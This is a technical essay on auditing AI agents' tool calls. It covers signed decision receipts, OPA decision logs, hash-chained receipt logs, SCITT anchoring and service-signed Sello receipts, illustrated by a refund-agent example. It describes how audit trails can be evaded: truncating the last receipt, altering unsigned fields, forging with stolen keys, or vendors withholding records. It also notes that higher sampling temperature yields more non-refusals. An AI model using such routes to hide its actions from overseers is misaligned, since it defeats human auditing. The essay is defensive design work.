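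A matching digest shows that the reviewer has the policy text the issuer referred to when signing, but not that the engine evaluated that text. An honest issuer can record the wrong digest if someone changes the policy file after the decision and the issuer's software looks up the policy only when it writes the receipt. *CATP* (2026), another design for signed authorization receipts, avoids this error by copying the policy digest from the record made at the time of enforcement and never recomputing it from the current file. The paper acknowledges that a dishonest host could still write a false enforcement record.

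In the command-line demonstration of protect-mcp, by contrast, one command evaluates a proposed call, and a second command evaluates it again before signing the result. If the policy changed between the two commands, the receipt would contain the second decision. This is harmless in a demonstration, but in production the signed decision needs to be the one that allowed or blocked the call.

Farley requires any verifier that checks the policy to compare the receipt's digest with the policy currently in force. This makes sense for someone who relies on a receipt as permission to act now, but an auditor needs to know which policy was in force when the decision was made. Once the shop has moved to version 8, every correct receipt from version 7 will fail the comparison, and the failure does not show whether version 7 was in force at 14:02:10. The draft exempts archival checks from its suggested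 24-hour age limit for receipts, but not from the policy comparison.

Publishing the policy bundles also doesn't show which version was in force at the time of the decision. If versions 6, 7 and 8 are all available, a receipt naming any of them will match a genuine bundle. The bundle states when the issuer generated it, but the digest doesn't cover that time, and the policy may have taken effect at another time. A reviewer therefore needs a record of when each version was active. NVIDIA describes such a record in OpenShell, its software for running agents in a restricted environment. A command lists the policy revision active at each point in a run, including any revision loaded during the run.

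### What a rerun needs

*Before the Tool Call* (2026) expresses authorization as a function, `authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)`. T is the tool call with its parameters and context, P is the agent's identity, capabilities and limits, and Π is the policy. D is the decision and L is a signed log entry. The same inputs must always produce the same decision, and no AI model may take part in the evaluation.

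This property makes a denial reproducible only if T, P and Π contain everything that affects the decision. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, includes the same condition in its definition of a complete record. Such a record must contain enough to re-evaluate the authorization and detect tampering without access to the agent's reasoning or live systems. For the Acta receipt, the inputs to check are the policy text, the engine version, the call's arguments, any outside data and the time.

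The digest contains an engine name such as `cedar` but no version number, and a rerun on a different version could give a different answer even when the policy files are identical. According to Glama's copy of the protect-mcp documentation, a change since version 0.31 requires a call to pass both files when an operator supplies a Cedar policy and a second file of limits. The version could therefore affect the result if the Cedar policy permits a refund and the second file blocks it. The digest also has room for only one engine name, so a reviewer should check that it covers both files.

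Acta receipts omit raw arguments, so a receipt for the refund denial could include `issue_refund` but not the $180 that caused the denial. If the shop has kept the arguments, a reviewer can hash them and compare the result with the optional `payload_digest`.

This field can include a preview of the first 256 characters of the data, which for a refund would include the order number and the amount, despite the draft's own ban on arguments. Even without the preview, someone could guess a short input by hashing every possibility. Four-digit order numbers and whole-dollar amounts up to $1,000 give only about 10 million combinations, which an ordinary laptop can hash within a minute. The draft's optional commitment mode makes such guessing harder by adding at least 16 random bytes to each field before hashing. The holder can later reveal one field and its random bytes to an auditor. The draft does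 not specify how to use this mode for tool arguments.

*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) describes another compromise. The ordinary audit record contains the normalized values that the rules compared, the result of each rule, and digests of the policy and the call. The record doesn't need to contain the original text because authorized reviewers can use the digests to retrieve the underlying facts. Replay works only while those facts remain available. The paper's reference record also omits the user, organization, session, action, and a version number for the snapshot of facts, which anyone replaying a decision across several organizations would have to add.

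Some of the data needed to reproduce a denial is stored outside the receipt. A receipt with the decision `rate_limit` shows that a caller exceeded a limit, but the draft defines no field for the count or the period. A receipt can also record that an agent was `signed-known`, but the evidence used to assign that trust tier is elsewhere, and the tier may change in a later session. An optional `evidence` field can record the state of a check, such as whether consent was "satisfied" or "stale", with a reference to its source, but it cannot contain the raw evidence.

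`issued_at` records when the issuer created the receipt, which may be later than the evaluation. A difference of a few milliseconds seldom matters, but it could for a call made close to midnight under a daily limit, or for one made just as an approval expired.

An enforcement point can also deny a call without evaluating any rule, because it could not load the policy. Rerunning the policy will not reproduce that denial unless the reviewer also reproduces the loading failure.

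### Rerunning the refund

The complete inputs for the first refund attempt are version 7 of the shop's policy, the engine version, the refund of $180 for order 5512, the absence of an approval, and the time 14:02:10. With all of them, the engine returns "denied". The next table removes one input at a time and shows what a reviewer might reasonably use in its place:

| Missing input | Replacement | Result of the rerun |
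|---|---|---|
| None | None | Denied |
| Policy text | Version 8, with a $250 limit | Allowed |
| Engine version | The current version | Probably denied, but any difference could come from the engine |
| Arguments | None, because the receipt names only the tool | No result |
| Approval status | The approval desk's current entry, app-9 | Allowed |
| Time | The approval desk's full history, without a cut-off | Denied before 14:06:31, allowed afterwards |

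Missing arguments are easy to notice because the rule can't run without an amount. A missing policy or approval status is more dangerous. If replay software fills the gap with today's value, the rerun can finish normally and return "allowed", which makes it look as if the enforcement point made a mistake. The software should instead stop when an input is missing or clearly mark the result as hypothetical.

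A matching result can be misleading too. Versions 7 and 8 would both have denied a $300 refund that lacked an approval, so a reviewer using the wrong version would still reproduce the denial and might conclude that the record was complete. Checking the policy digest before the rerun prevents this mistake.

### Open Policy Agent's decision logs

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source engine that makes policy decisions for many kinds of software. Its logs keep much of what an Acta receipt leaves out. The sample event in OPA's *Decision Logs* records a client's request for permission to read `/salary/bob`. It includes a unique decision ID, the policy bundle's revision, the full input, the result, the time and, in its labels, the engine version (v1.19.0).

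If the refund shop used OPA, it could send this as the input for the first attempt:

`{"tool":"issue_refund","order":"5512","amount":180,"approval":null}`

The log would then contain the amount and the lack of an approval. This is enough to reproduce the denial when combined with the policy bundle and the engine version. The shop could also include its attempt identifier in the input, since the decision ID identifies only OPA's evaluation.

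The two formats compare as follows:

| Input or protection | Acta decision receipt | OPA decision log |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | Optional digest of the files | Bundle revision |
| Engine version | None, only a name within the digest | Included in the sample's labels |
| Arguments | Excluded, with an optional digest | Included unless masked |
| Outside data | Optional trust tiers and evidence states | Depends on how the data reached OPA |
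| Time | Creation of the receipt | The decision |
| Signature | Required | No documented field |

A bundle revision is weaker than a digest. The revision in OPA's sample is Base64-encoded text containing the name `sys/catalog` and the number 4071. A reviewer can use it to look up a bundle but cannot verify the bundle by hashing it and comparing the result with the revision. The shop would have to keep every old bundle and make sure that nobody reused a revision.

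OPA can remove or replace sensitive values before it uploads a log. It lists the affected fields under `erased` or `masked`, so a reviewer knows which values are missing. An Acta receipt without a `payload_digest` has no such notice, although a reviewer can tell from the draft's general ban that the arguments are absent.

Outside data is harder to recover. Open Policy Agent's *External Data* describes five ways to supply it, and each leaves a different trail:

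| How the data reaches OPA | Where a reviewer can find it |
|---|---|
| In a signed login token | In the logged input, unless masked |
| Directly in the input | In the logged input, unless masked |
| In a policy bundle | In an archived copy of that bundle |
| Pushed separately into OPA's memory | In the sender's own history, if it kept one |
| Fetched during the evaluation | In the cache of non-deterministic values, if logged |

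The original database is not always a good substitute for these records. OPA's documentation gives an example in which a bundle server copies data every five minutes and OPA downloads a new bundle every two, so OPA's copy can be up to seven minutes old. If a supervisor's approval reached OPA this way, OPA could deny the second refund attempt at 14:06:44 even though the approval desk had recorded the approval 13 seconds earlier. A reviewer would reproduce the denial with the data OPA had, but would get "allowed" with the approval desk's database.

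Data fetched during an evaluation may change soon afterward, so OPA can store the inputs and outputs of such requests in the `nd_builtin_cache` field. The documentation says the field is for debugging and "decision replay". Open Policy Agent's *Configuration* shows that it is off by default. Even when it is on, OPA drops the field and sends the rest of the event if the full event would exceed the upload limit, which is 32,768 bytes after compression by default. A team that depends on this data for audits should raise the limit, or fetch the values beforehand and include them in the input.

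The log can also omit whole events, because operators can write rules that drop selected decisions and OPA discards events that exceed a configured rate. A reviewer can still reproduce an individual denial from an incomplete log but cannot use it to count all denials.

### Replay against the current policy

In some software, "replay" means evaluating an old input against the current policy instead of the original one. Styra's *Overview* describes a replay button that does this in Styra DAS, a commercial management service for OPA. Once version 8 is in force, clicking it for the first $180 refund would return "allowed". *Faramesh* also allows replay under a new policy or a new state. Before changing a policy, the shop can use this kind of replay to see which past refunds the new rule would have treated differently. To reproduce the old decision, the reviewer has to restore the old policy first.

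Styra also has to handle masked inputs, so during a replay the service sets a variable that policies can detect. If the log no longer contains the original login token, for example, a policy can read a decoded copy instead. The replay can then repeat the later rules but not the check of the token's signature.

According to Styra's *Using External Bundles*, the replay feature can also return incomplete results because it has no access to policies or data in externally hosted bundles. By default, the service keeps archived decisions for 14 days and searchable ones for 3 days, which is short for audits. The shop would need a longer archive to replay a refund decision that a customer disputes a month later.

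### When the agent itself refuses

Acta's restraint receipt can record a denial whether a policy blocked the call or the agent declined to make it. The receipt requires an agent identifier, the version of the agent's identity document, the tool name and a decision of `allow` or `deny`. An optional field, `denial_type`, is either `policy-block` or `agent-refusal`. The draft's example is a policy block on a tool called `rm_rf`, named after a command that deletes files and folders.

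Because `denial_type` is optional, a valid restraint receipt can record a denial without showing whether the policy or the agent was responsible. The receipt type also has no defined field for a policy digest, so a reviewer needs a matching decision receipt to rerun even a policy block. For a refusal, the agent version refers to an identity document that contains a name, version numbers, a creation date and a public key, but the model and prompt have to come from the run manifest.

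Suppose a customer asks for an $80 refund and the model replies that it cannot help. No tool call reaches the enforcement point, so it has nothing to evaluate. The software around the model has to recognize the reply as a refusal and report it. If a reviewer later runs version 7 of the policy on an $80 refund, the engine correctly returns "allowed". This result does not contradict the refusal, because the refusal came from the model and not from the policy.

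As with tool calls, asking the model again is not a reliable check. A setting called temperature controls how often a model chooses less likely words. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) took prompts that models refused when they always chose the most likely next word, then randomly sampled ten responses to each. With ordinary sampling, the share of prompts that received at least one coherent non-refusal grew as the temperature rose. The tests included temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, higher than many deployments use, and the prompts came from safety datasets rather than tool-using agents, so the size of the effect may differ for a refund agent. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) also links inconsistent refusals to temperature and the random seed.

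A refusal receipt should point to the stored model output so that a reviewer can check whether the model declined the refund and whether the surrounding software labeled the reply correctly.

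## What a chain of receipts can and cannot prove

Reproducing the refund denial checks only one receipt. Someone may have altered or removed the receipts around it, and chaining them makes most such changes detectable. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) defines a small chained format that a reviewer can check offline. The document is an individual Internet-Draft, dated 16 August 2026 and expiring on 17 February 2027. Sahu reports that commercial macOS software already uses the format.

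### The receipt and its signed bytes

A log in this format is a text file with one JSON receipt on each line. The signer is normally the enforcement point, not the agent. The draft defines nine members, as JSON calls its named fields:

| Member | Status | Signed | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `step_id` | Required | Yes | Identifier for the action, unique within the log |
| `action_id` | Required | Yes | The kind of action, such as a tool name |
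| `params` | Required | Yes | Any structured detail about the action |
| `success` | Required | Yes | Whether the action succeeded |
| `ts_ms` | Required | Yes | Time in milliseconds since the start of 1970 |
| `actor` | Optional | Yes | The agent and the user |
| `prev_hash` | Required after the first receipt | Yes | Digest of the previous line |
| `public_key` | Required | No | The signer's public key |
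| `signature` | Required | No | The signature, made with the Ed25519 algorithm |

To sign a receipt, the signer writes the first seven members as compact JSON, in the order of the table, and leaves out `actor` or `prev_hash` if the receipt has none. Field names inside `params` go in sorted order at every level. For the successful refund attempt, with invented values and shortened digests, the signed bytes are:

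`{"step_id":"s-3","action_id":"issue_refund","params":{"amount_cents":18000,"approval":"app-9","attempt":"att-2","decision":"allowed","order":"5512","policy_digest":"sha256:4d0c…","run":"run-41"},"success":true,"ts_ms":1788271604000,"prev_hash":"7b1e…"}`

Sahu advises using whole numbers because programs differ in how they write fractions, so the amount is in cents. The receipt's outer fields are in a different order from the canonical JSON scheme, which would put `action_id` first. A reviewer who uses a standard canonicalization library will therefore see valid signatures fail verification. Sahu kept this order because existing software already signs receipts this way.

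Each receipt is linked to the one before it by `prev_hash`, the SHA-256 digest of the previous line exactly as it appears in the file, without the newline at the end. The digest covers the previous receipt's key, signature and any extra members. Because the signature covers `prev_hash`, each signature also commits the signer to every earlier line.

### The six verification steps

A verifier performs these steps on each line in turn:

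1. Parse the line as JSON.
2. Check that the required members are present and have the right types.
3. Rebuild the signed bytes.
4. Verify the signature with the receipt's `public_key`.
5. Check that the first line has no `prev_hash`, and that every later line's `prev_hash` matches the digest of the line before it.
6. Compare `public_key` with a copy of the signer's key obtained independently of the log.

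The verifier must report where each failure occurred. It must not skip a malformed line or report overall success if any line failed. Without step 6, a log forged under a new key would pass.

### Changing a five-receipt chain

Suppose the refund agent makes a mistake at the end of its run. It repeats the refund, and the enforcement point accepts the same approval a second time. The log has one receipt for each attempt and one for the approval:

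| Line | Time | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:10 | att-1: refund of $180 denied |
| 2 | 14:06:31 | app-9: refund of up to $180 approved |
| 3 | 14:06:44 | att-2: $180 paid |
| 4 | 14:06:58 | att-3: confirmation letter emailed |
| 5 | 14:07:20 | att-4: $180 paid again |

An employee can write to the file but does not have the signing key. Starting from the intact log each time, the employee makes one change:

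| Change | Signatures | Chain | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit receipt 2 to approve $500 | Failure at line 2 | Break at line 3 | Failure |
| Delete receipt 3 | All valid | Break at the new line 3 | Failure |
| Delete receipt 5 | All valid | No break | Success |

Editing receipt 2 invalidates its signature and the link from line 3. Lines 4 and 5 still pass because line 3 has not changed. If the employee had only added a space between two fields of receipt 2, the chain would still break at line 3, but the signature would verify because the verifier rebuilds the signed bytes without spaces.

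After the employee deletes receipt 3, receipt 4 follows receipt 2 but still contains the digest of the missing line. The employee cannot correct that digest without invalidating the signature. The verifier can locate the break but cannot tell how many receipts are missing, because receipts have no sequence numbers. Sahu lists adding them as an open issue. The verifier would also detect the deletion of the first receipt, because the new first line would contain a `prev_hash`.

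The deletion of receipt 5 goes unnoticed because each receipt refers only to the one before it, and receipt 5 is the last. Melegassi (2026) points out in *The MVPS Operational Log Format* that cutting a valid log short at any line leaves another valid log. Farley adds that the most recent receipt is usually the one an operator would most like to hide, and in this case it is the only record of the duplicate payment.

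### Recording the length somewhere else

Detecting the missing receipt requires information from outside the log. The minimum is a signed statement that identifies the log and gives the number of receipts and the digest of the last line, known as the head. If the shop had signed such a statement for five receipts, a reviewer with only four would know one was missing. Sahu requires such an external record wherever an operator needs to detect truncation, but leaves its format to a future revision.

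The statement must be stored where the operator cannot rewrite it. If the shop stores it beside the log, Farley notes, whoever deletes the last receipt can delete the statement too. Without a statement, a verifier should report only that it checked the log's integrity, not that the log is complete. *PALA-1 Audit Records* (2026), another Internet-Draft, similarly distinguishes internal consistency, completeness and existence at a given time.

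Longer intervals between statements also leave more time for undetected removals. If the shop publishes a statement every hour, an employee at 14:30 could remove any number of receipts from the end of the refund run without contradicting the 14:00 statement. A statement signed at 14:07:00 would not help with the duplicate payment either, because it would correctly give a length of four. If the log has grown since a statement was signed, a reviewer should compare the statement only with the lines it covers, here the first four, and not reject the log for being longer.

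### Limits that remain in an intact chain

A valid chain does not prove that the log is complete, because the signer may never have recorded some actions. Sahu therefore accepts the claim that nobody has altered a log since it was written, but rejects the claim that it shows everything the agent did. Finding an unrecorded action requires another source, such as a list of expected attempts drawn up beforehand.

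The chain alone cannot protect against a stolen signing key. With the key, the employee could change the approval to $500, re-sign receipt 2, then update and re-sign lines 3, 4 and 5. All six steps would pass. An earlier external statement would expose the change because the digest of line 5 would be different, but only for receipts the statement covered.

The times in the receipts come from the signer's own clock, so if it runs an hour slow, every receipt will have a valid signature over the wrong time. A time-stamping service can sign the head's digest, which proves that the receipts existed by the time of that signature but not how much earlier the signer created them. The order of the lines shows the sequence in which the signer wrote the receipts, even if the clock was wrong.

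Each chain can have only one writer. If two processes append receipts at the same time, both may use the digest of the same earlier line. The second receipt then fails step 5, and the break looks like a deletion. Sahu recommends a separate log for each signer and forbids rewriting lines to merge logs. A run whose sub-agents have their own enforcement points can therefore leave several chains with no `prev_hash` connecting them.

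### Where to put the linking identifiers

The nine members include no policy version, run identifier or attempt identifier. `step_id` cannot reliably serve as an attempt identifier, because one attempt may produce separate receipts for its decision and its outcome.

In Sahu's test data, the first receipt records a decision under a rule called `npm-publish`, and the second, 12 seconds later, records a user's approval under the same rule. Neither receipt gives the rule's version, and the approval does not contain the `step_id` of the earlier decision. If two publishing requests had been waiting, a reviewer could not tell which one the user had approved. The reviewer could not rely on `prev_hash`, because it identifies the previous line in the file, which may concern an unrelated action.

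The refund shop can solve this by putting the policy digest and all its linking identifiers in `params`, as in the signed bytes above. The signature then covers them. Sahu does not define names for these fields, so companies may choose different ones.

The draft also allows extra members outside `params` and suggests correlation identifiers as one use for them. This is riskier because the receipt's own signature does not cover extra members. Suppose the shop adds `"run_id":"run-41"` this way:

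| Change | Signature | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| `run_id` on receipt 2 becomes `run-42` | Valid | Break at line 3 |
| `run_id` on receipt 5 becomes `run-42` | Valid | No break |

After the second change, the duplicate payment appears to belong to another run and every check passes. If the log is still in use, a signer that reads the last line back from the file will put the altered line's digest in receipt 6, and the chain will then protect the false value. A single receipt that the shop sends to a customer has the same weakness, because no later receipt comes with it.

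### How Acta and Agent Audit Trail differ

Acta receipts can form a chain through an optional field, `previousReceiptHash`, which holds the SHA-256 digest of the whole previous receipt, including the signature, in canonical JSON form. If a database stores receipts and exports them with different spacing, Acta's links still match, whereas Sahu's break. However, every verifier has to canonicalize Acta receipts in the same way.

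Sahu argues that hashing exact bytes also protects extra members that a canonicalized digest would exclude. This objection to canonicalization does not apply to revision 03 of Acta, which canonicalizes the complete receipt. Acta's signature also covers everything in the payload, so an extra run identifier placed there would be protected even on the last receipt. Because the link is optional, a receipt without one could be the first in a chain or belong to no chain. If the issuer never chained its receipts, someone could delete any of them unnoticed.

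*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, revised on 19 August 2026, proposes a fuller record. Each record has 12 required fields, including the agent's identifier and version, the session, the type of action, its outcome, and the digest of the previous record. Another required field, `record_phase`, indicates whether the recorder wrote the record before, during or after the action. A denied decision must have the value `pre_execution`, because a record written afterwards would not show that the denial came first. But the recorder sets this value itself and can set it wrongly.

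| | Sahu | Farley (Acta) | Sharif |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to previous record | Required after the first | Optional | Required after the first |
| Bytes in the link's digest | Exact previous line | Canonical receipt | Canonical record |
| Signature | Required | Required | Optional |
| Policy | Only in `params` | Optional digest | Optional reference in decision records |
| Session | No member | Optional | Required |
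| Record count | None | None | Recommended in the closing record |

Sharif's example follows a £500 payment through six records: the session's start, a sanctions check, the response to that check, the decision to pay, the payment, and the session's close. The decision names `payment-policy-v3.2`, and the payment record contains the decision's identifier in `authorization_record_id`. Sahu's test data lacks this link. However, none of the six records is signed, so anyone who can rewrite the whole file could change the amount and recompute the chain.

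The closing record includes a digest computed from all the links in the session. Sharif recommends storing a copy of this digest in a separate append-only system and having someone other than the agent's operator run the append-only store of records. Removing the end of a session also removes the closing record. A reviewer can see that the closing record is missing but cannot tell a deletion from a crash.

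Sharif also lets an operator erase personal data by replacing a record with a "tombstone". The tombstone keeps the original record's digest so that a verifier can accept the mismatch with the next link. It keeps the original signature too, but the signature no longer matches the changed record and cannot show who made the replacement. The rules set the tombstone's outcome to "success", so if the shop erased the first refund attempt, a search for denied actions would miss it.

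### Anchoring a chain with SCITT

The shop still needs somewhere outside its control to put the length and head of its log. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) defines Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT), an architecture for publishing signed statements in transparency logs. Unlike the receipt drafts, this document has the consensus of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published it in June 2026 as RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard. It is written mainly for software supply chains, but its mechanism does not depend on what a statement contains.

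To anchor the five-receipt log, the shop signs a statement containing the log's identifier, the count of five and the digest of line 5. The statement must use COSE, a binary format for signed data, so the shop cannot submit one of Sahu's JSON lines unchanged. A transparency service verifies the signature, applies its registration policy, adds the statement to its own log and returns a signed proof of inclusion. RFC 9943 calls this proof a "receipt", but it records the statement's entry in the service's log, not an agent's call. A reviewer with the service's public key can check the proof offline.

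The service's log must be append-only, and every reader must see the same sequence of statements. If an employee deletes receipt 5, the registered count remains five. The reviewer should get the latest statement from the service, because the shop could supply an older one with a count of four and a genuine proof. Each statement names its issuer and subject, so the reviewer can look for all statements about the same log. Birkholz and colleagues warn that statements may be registered in a different order from the one in which they were signed. The count is therefore a better guide to the latest state than a statement's position in the service's log.

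The shop could also stop registering statements whenever it had something to hide. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, an individual Internet-Draft (Mih, 2026), requires the log's operator to declare a maximum interval between statements, so that a missing one is noticeable. Each statement also includes the size and commitment of the previous one. A witness that supports the design refuses any statement that does not extend the last one it accepted. An ordinary SCITT service does not have to make this check and could register two conflicting histories, although both would remain visible.

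Mih's design replaces the simple chain with a structure based on Merkle trees. The witness can then confirm that the log has only grown by checking a short proof, without seeing any receipts. With Sahu's chain, the witness would need every line added since the last statement. The witness must also be independent, because one run by the shop would be another copy under the shop's control.

Another option is to register every receipt. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) defines receipts that can be used with SCITT in this way. A reviewer could then look up each receipt at the service, but the shop would have to register one for every action. It could submit digests instead of full receipts to keep the contents private.

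Registration, like a signature, does not make a statement true. The shop could also keep the duplicate refund in a second log that it never registers. The payment service's independent record could reveal that refund.

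## Receipts signed by the service that was called

In 2025, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, left some file reads out of customers' audit logs. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, Microsoft fixed the flaw on 17 August 2025 but reportedly chose not to notify customers. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* points out that organizations therefore did not know their logs were incomplete.

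Signatures and hash chains protect only the entries a system writes, so exposing an omitted entry requires independent evidence. The refund shop has the same problem if it rents its support agent from a vendor. The vendor runs the agent, keeps the log and holds the signing key, so it could leave out the duplicate $180 payment. But the payment service received both requests, and the vendor does not control that service's records.

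*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) builds on this with a protocol called Sello, in which each service an agent calls signs a receipt for what it received and did. In Sello's terms, the shop is the agent's owner and the vendor is its operator. Sello is one independent researcher's proposal. It has working software, but no service had adopted it when the paper appeared.

### How the owner finds a receipt

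With every call, the agent presents an authorization token, a signed text that gives it permission to use the service. In Sello, the token also contains the owner's public encryption key and can list the transparency logs to use. When the agent requests a refund, the payment service follows these steps:

1. Verify the token's signature.
2. Pay the refund, or refuse it under the service's own rules.
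3. Record the type of action, the SHA-256 digests of the canonical input and output, the time, and a status of `success`, `error` or `denied`.
4. Encrypt this record with the owner's public key.
5. Add a readable header, then sign the header and the encrypted record together.
6. Submit the signed receipt to a log.
7. Receive the log's proof of inclusion.

The header contains the service's key identifier, the log's address and this value:

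`sello_token_ref = SHA-256(token bytes)`

The payment service and the shop share the token digest as an identifier. The service computes it from the token it received, and the shop from its own copy. The shop then searches the logs for that value. For each result, it checks that the log's address matches the one in the header, verifies the proof of inclusion, looks up the service's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the record. It rejects any receipt that fails any of these checks.

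If the shop issues a new token for each run, the digest works as a run identifier. If the agent uses one token for a month, the digest groups all of that month's refunds together. If a token expires mid-run, the run's receipts will be split between two digests. The shop also has to keep each token, or at least its digest, for as long as it may want to look up the receipts.

The receipt has no standard field for an attempt identifier, although services can add their own fields. Without an identifier, the owner can mistake two separate calls for duplicates. To catch a service that signs one event twice, Figuera has the owner merge receipts with the same service key, token digest, action type, input digest, output digest and time to the nearest second. The shop's two payments were 36 seconds apart, so their receipts would stay separate. If the agent had sent both requests within one second and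 the service had answered each with only "ok", the shop would have counted one payment. A unique payment number in each answer would prevent this because the output digests would differ.

The shop needs a copy of the request to confirm the amount because the record contains only digests. Outsiders might work out a request from Acta's `payload_digest` by hashing every possibility, but they cannot do this with Sello, whose digests are inside the encrypted record.

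### Four properties and one adversary

Figuera describes four properties that a protocol of this kind needs:

| Property | In the refund case | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-side signing | The payment service signs with a key the vendor does not have | The vendor could forge receipts |
| Encryption to the owner | Only the shop can read the record | Anyone could read about the shop's payments |
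| Public transparency log | Independent witnesses also sign the state of the log | The shop would have to trust whoever stored the receipts |
| Owner-side discovery | The shop searches by token digest | The shop would depend on others to pass receipts on |

He compares Sello with seven other designs and credits none of them with receiver-side signing. This is too strict for Signet, a project for tool servers, because he himself says that servers using it have been able to sign their responses with their own keys since version 0.4.

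The token contains the shop's encryption key so that the vendor cannot substitute its own key and become the only party able to read the receipts. Changing the key would invalidate the token's signature. This protection fails if the vendor also issues the tokens. Only the shop has the decryption key, so an outside auditor needs the shop's help to read a receipt. Figuera suggests also encrypting each receipt to a regulator's key, but has not built this.

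The design assumes an adversary who controls the agent, the vendor's servers, the network path and all the vendor's monitoring. The adversary can also read the public log and submit anything to it, but does not have the services' signing keys or the owner's decryption key. The design also assumes that at least one service the agent calls is honest. Under these assumptions, the adversary cannot forge an honest service's receipts or read their contents. However, the receipt headers are readable, so anyone can see which service signed each receipt and which receipts belong to the same token.

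Anyone who steals the payment service's signing key can forge a receipt and date it before the theft. When applying a revocation, Sello therefore ignores the receipt's date and uses the time the log added the entry. The owner rejects entries added at or after the revocation time, but forged receipts added between the theft and that time will still pass.

Receipts require little computation. On an Apple M2 laptop, creating a receipt took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took 0.28 milliseconds. Each receipt was 467 bytes, regardless of the request's size. Figuera estimates that an owner could verify 100,000 receipts with about 32 seconds of processor time. He ran these tests against a mock log inside the same program, so the figures exclude network time and any delay at a real log.

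A service can answer the agent first and submit the receipt in the background, so the agent doesn't have to wait. The Python kit that Sello released in June 2026 supports this. But if the payment service crashes between the two steps, it may have paid a refund without publishing a receipt.

### Missing receipts

Zhao argues that a claim to log every external action needs checking in both directions against an independent record. Every external action in the vendor's log should have a receipt, and every receipt should have a log entry. If the vendor left out the duplicate payment, the shop would find this:

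| Event | Vendor's log | Sello receipt |
|---|---|---|
| att-1: refund denied | Present | None |
| att-2: $180 paid | Present | From the payment service |
| att-3: confirmation letter emailed | Present | None |
| att-4: $180 paid again | None | From the payment service |

The receipt for att-4 is enough to contradict a claim that the vendor's log is complete. There is no receipt for att-1 because the enforcement point blocked the call before it reached the payment service. Sello's `denied` status covers only refusals by the service itself.

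The missing receipt for att-3 is harder to interpret. The mail service may never have adopted Sello, or a submission to the log may have failed. Figuera suggests that when an agent reports a call without a matching receipt, either the agent is lying or the service is colluding, but this leaves out both possibilities.

The vendor can also avoid receipts by using services that do not issue them. If it paid customers through such a service, the shop would find no receipts, just as if the agent had done nothing. The same could happen if the payment service still accepted an older access key, because a call made with that key would not supply the shop's encryption key. As a partial remedy, Figuera proposes "heartbeat" receipts, which selected services would publish at regular intervals whether or not the agent called them. A missing heartbeat would suggest interference or an outage, but heartbeats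 would not reveal a call to a service outside the scheme.

A dishonest payment service could help the vendor by signing a false receipt or publishing none. Figuera points out that if an action involves calls to several services, only a genuine action will have receipts from all of them. Checking for every receipt might work for a travel booking that involves an airline, a hotel and a bank. The refund involves only the payment service, so the shop would need other evidence, such as its bank statement.

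Even if every service cooperates, the shop may not receive every receipt. A proof of inclusion shows that a receipt is in the log, but not that the search returned every match. If the log contains 20 matching receipts and a search returns 10, all 10 will verify. Receipts can be missing without any dishonesty, because Sello's reference log is Rekor, a public log for software signatures that does not index arbitrary header fields such as the token digest. Sello's design depends on searching by that digest, so it may need an extra index, which could be incomplete.

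Figuera lists three remedies. A log could sign a statement that its search results are exhaustive, services could publish each receipt to several independent logs, or the owner could download the whole log and search it. Downloading the whole log is resource-intensive, but the owner doesn't have to trust the log's search results. The first version of Sello does not guarantee a complete set of receipts.

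A genuine receipt may also cover only part of an event. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a provider that recorded digests of content from 3,413 public addresses. The provider had to exclude 82 of them because its software might have read only part of the content. In 74 cases, the software stopped reading at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. The digests were correct only for the part it had read. A service that hashed a long response this way would sign a correct digest of an incomplete answer. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want important records to include whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what the recorder excluded.

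### Why a service would sign

Signing creates work for the payment service but mainly benefits the shop. Figuera concedes that services currently have no reason to adopt Sello. He suggests this could change if regulators required receipts, if payment systems made settlement depend on them, or if customers paid more for services that issued them.

One existing example is an extension to x402, a protocol for charging for individual web requests. *Signed Offers & Receipts* describes how the server signs its price before payment and signs a receipt after it has been paid and has responded successfully. The receipt contains the requested web address, the payer, the payment network and the time. It has no digest of the request or the response, so it is evidence that the server responded, but not of what the response contained.

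The x402 receipt also omits the amount and has no identifier that links it to a specific offer. The client software compares the web address, the network and the payer, and by default requires the receipt to be less than an hour old. If an agent bought the same item twice within an hour at different prices, each receipt would match both offers. An optional transaction identifier would let a reviewer look up the amount, but x402 leaves it off by default for privacy. The server sends the receipt to the client, which in the shop's case is the vendor's agent, so the vendor could discard it.

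*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids the adoption problem because the service doesn't have to change anything. In a "Web Proof", a notary certifies the transcript of an encrypted web connection. This typically added less than three times the overhead of a direct call. But the party running the agent, here the vendor, delivers the proofs and could withhold the one for the duplicate refund. With Sello, the payment service itself publishes the receipt. The guarantees in *VET Your Agent* don't cover withheld results or collusion with the service.

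### Why a different key is not enough

Sello's registry tells the shop which key belongs to the payment service, but not who controls that service. Farley deals with this question in the rules for Acta's optional `evidence` field, where the issuer of a receipt can include statements by other parties. A verifier may count a statement as independent evidence only if it meets four conditions:

1. The statement has its own signature.
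2. The verifier obtained the source's public key from outside the receipt, and the key's identifier matches the one in the statement.
3. The verifier's own trust policy identifies the key as belonging to a party that the receipt's signer does not control.
4. The signature verifies over the statement's canonical form.

The third condition is necessary because anyone can create any number of keys. The vendor could generate a second key, label it "approval desk" and sign a statement that a supervisor had approved the refund. The two keys would differ and both signatures would verify, but the vendor would have produced both records. The shop cannot detect this by checking the receipt, so it has to find out who holds the key by other means, such as a contract or a meeting with the approval desk's staff.

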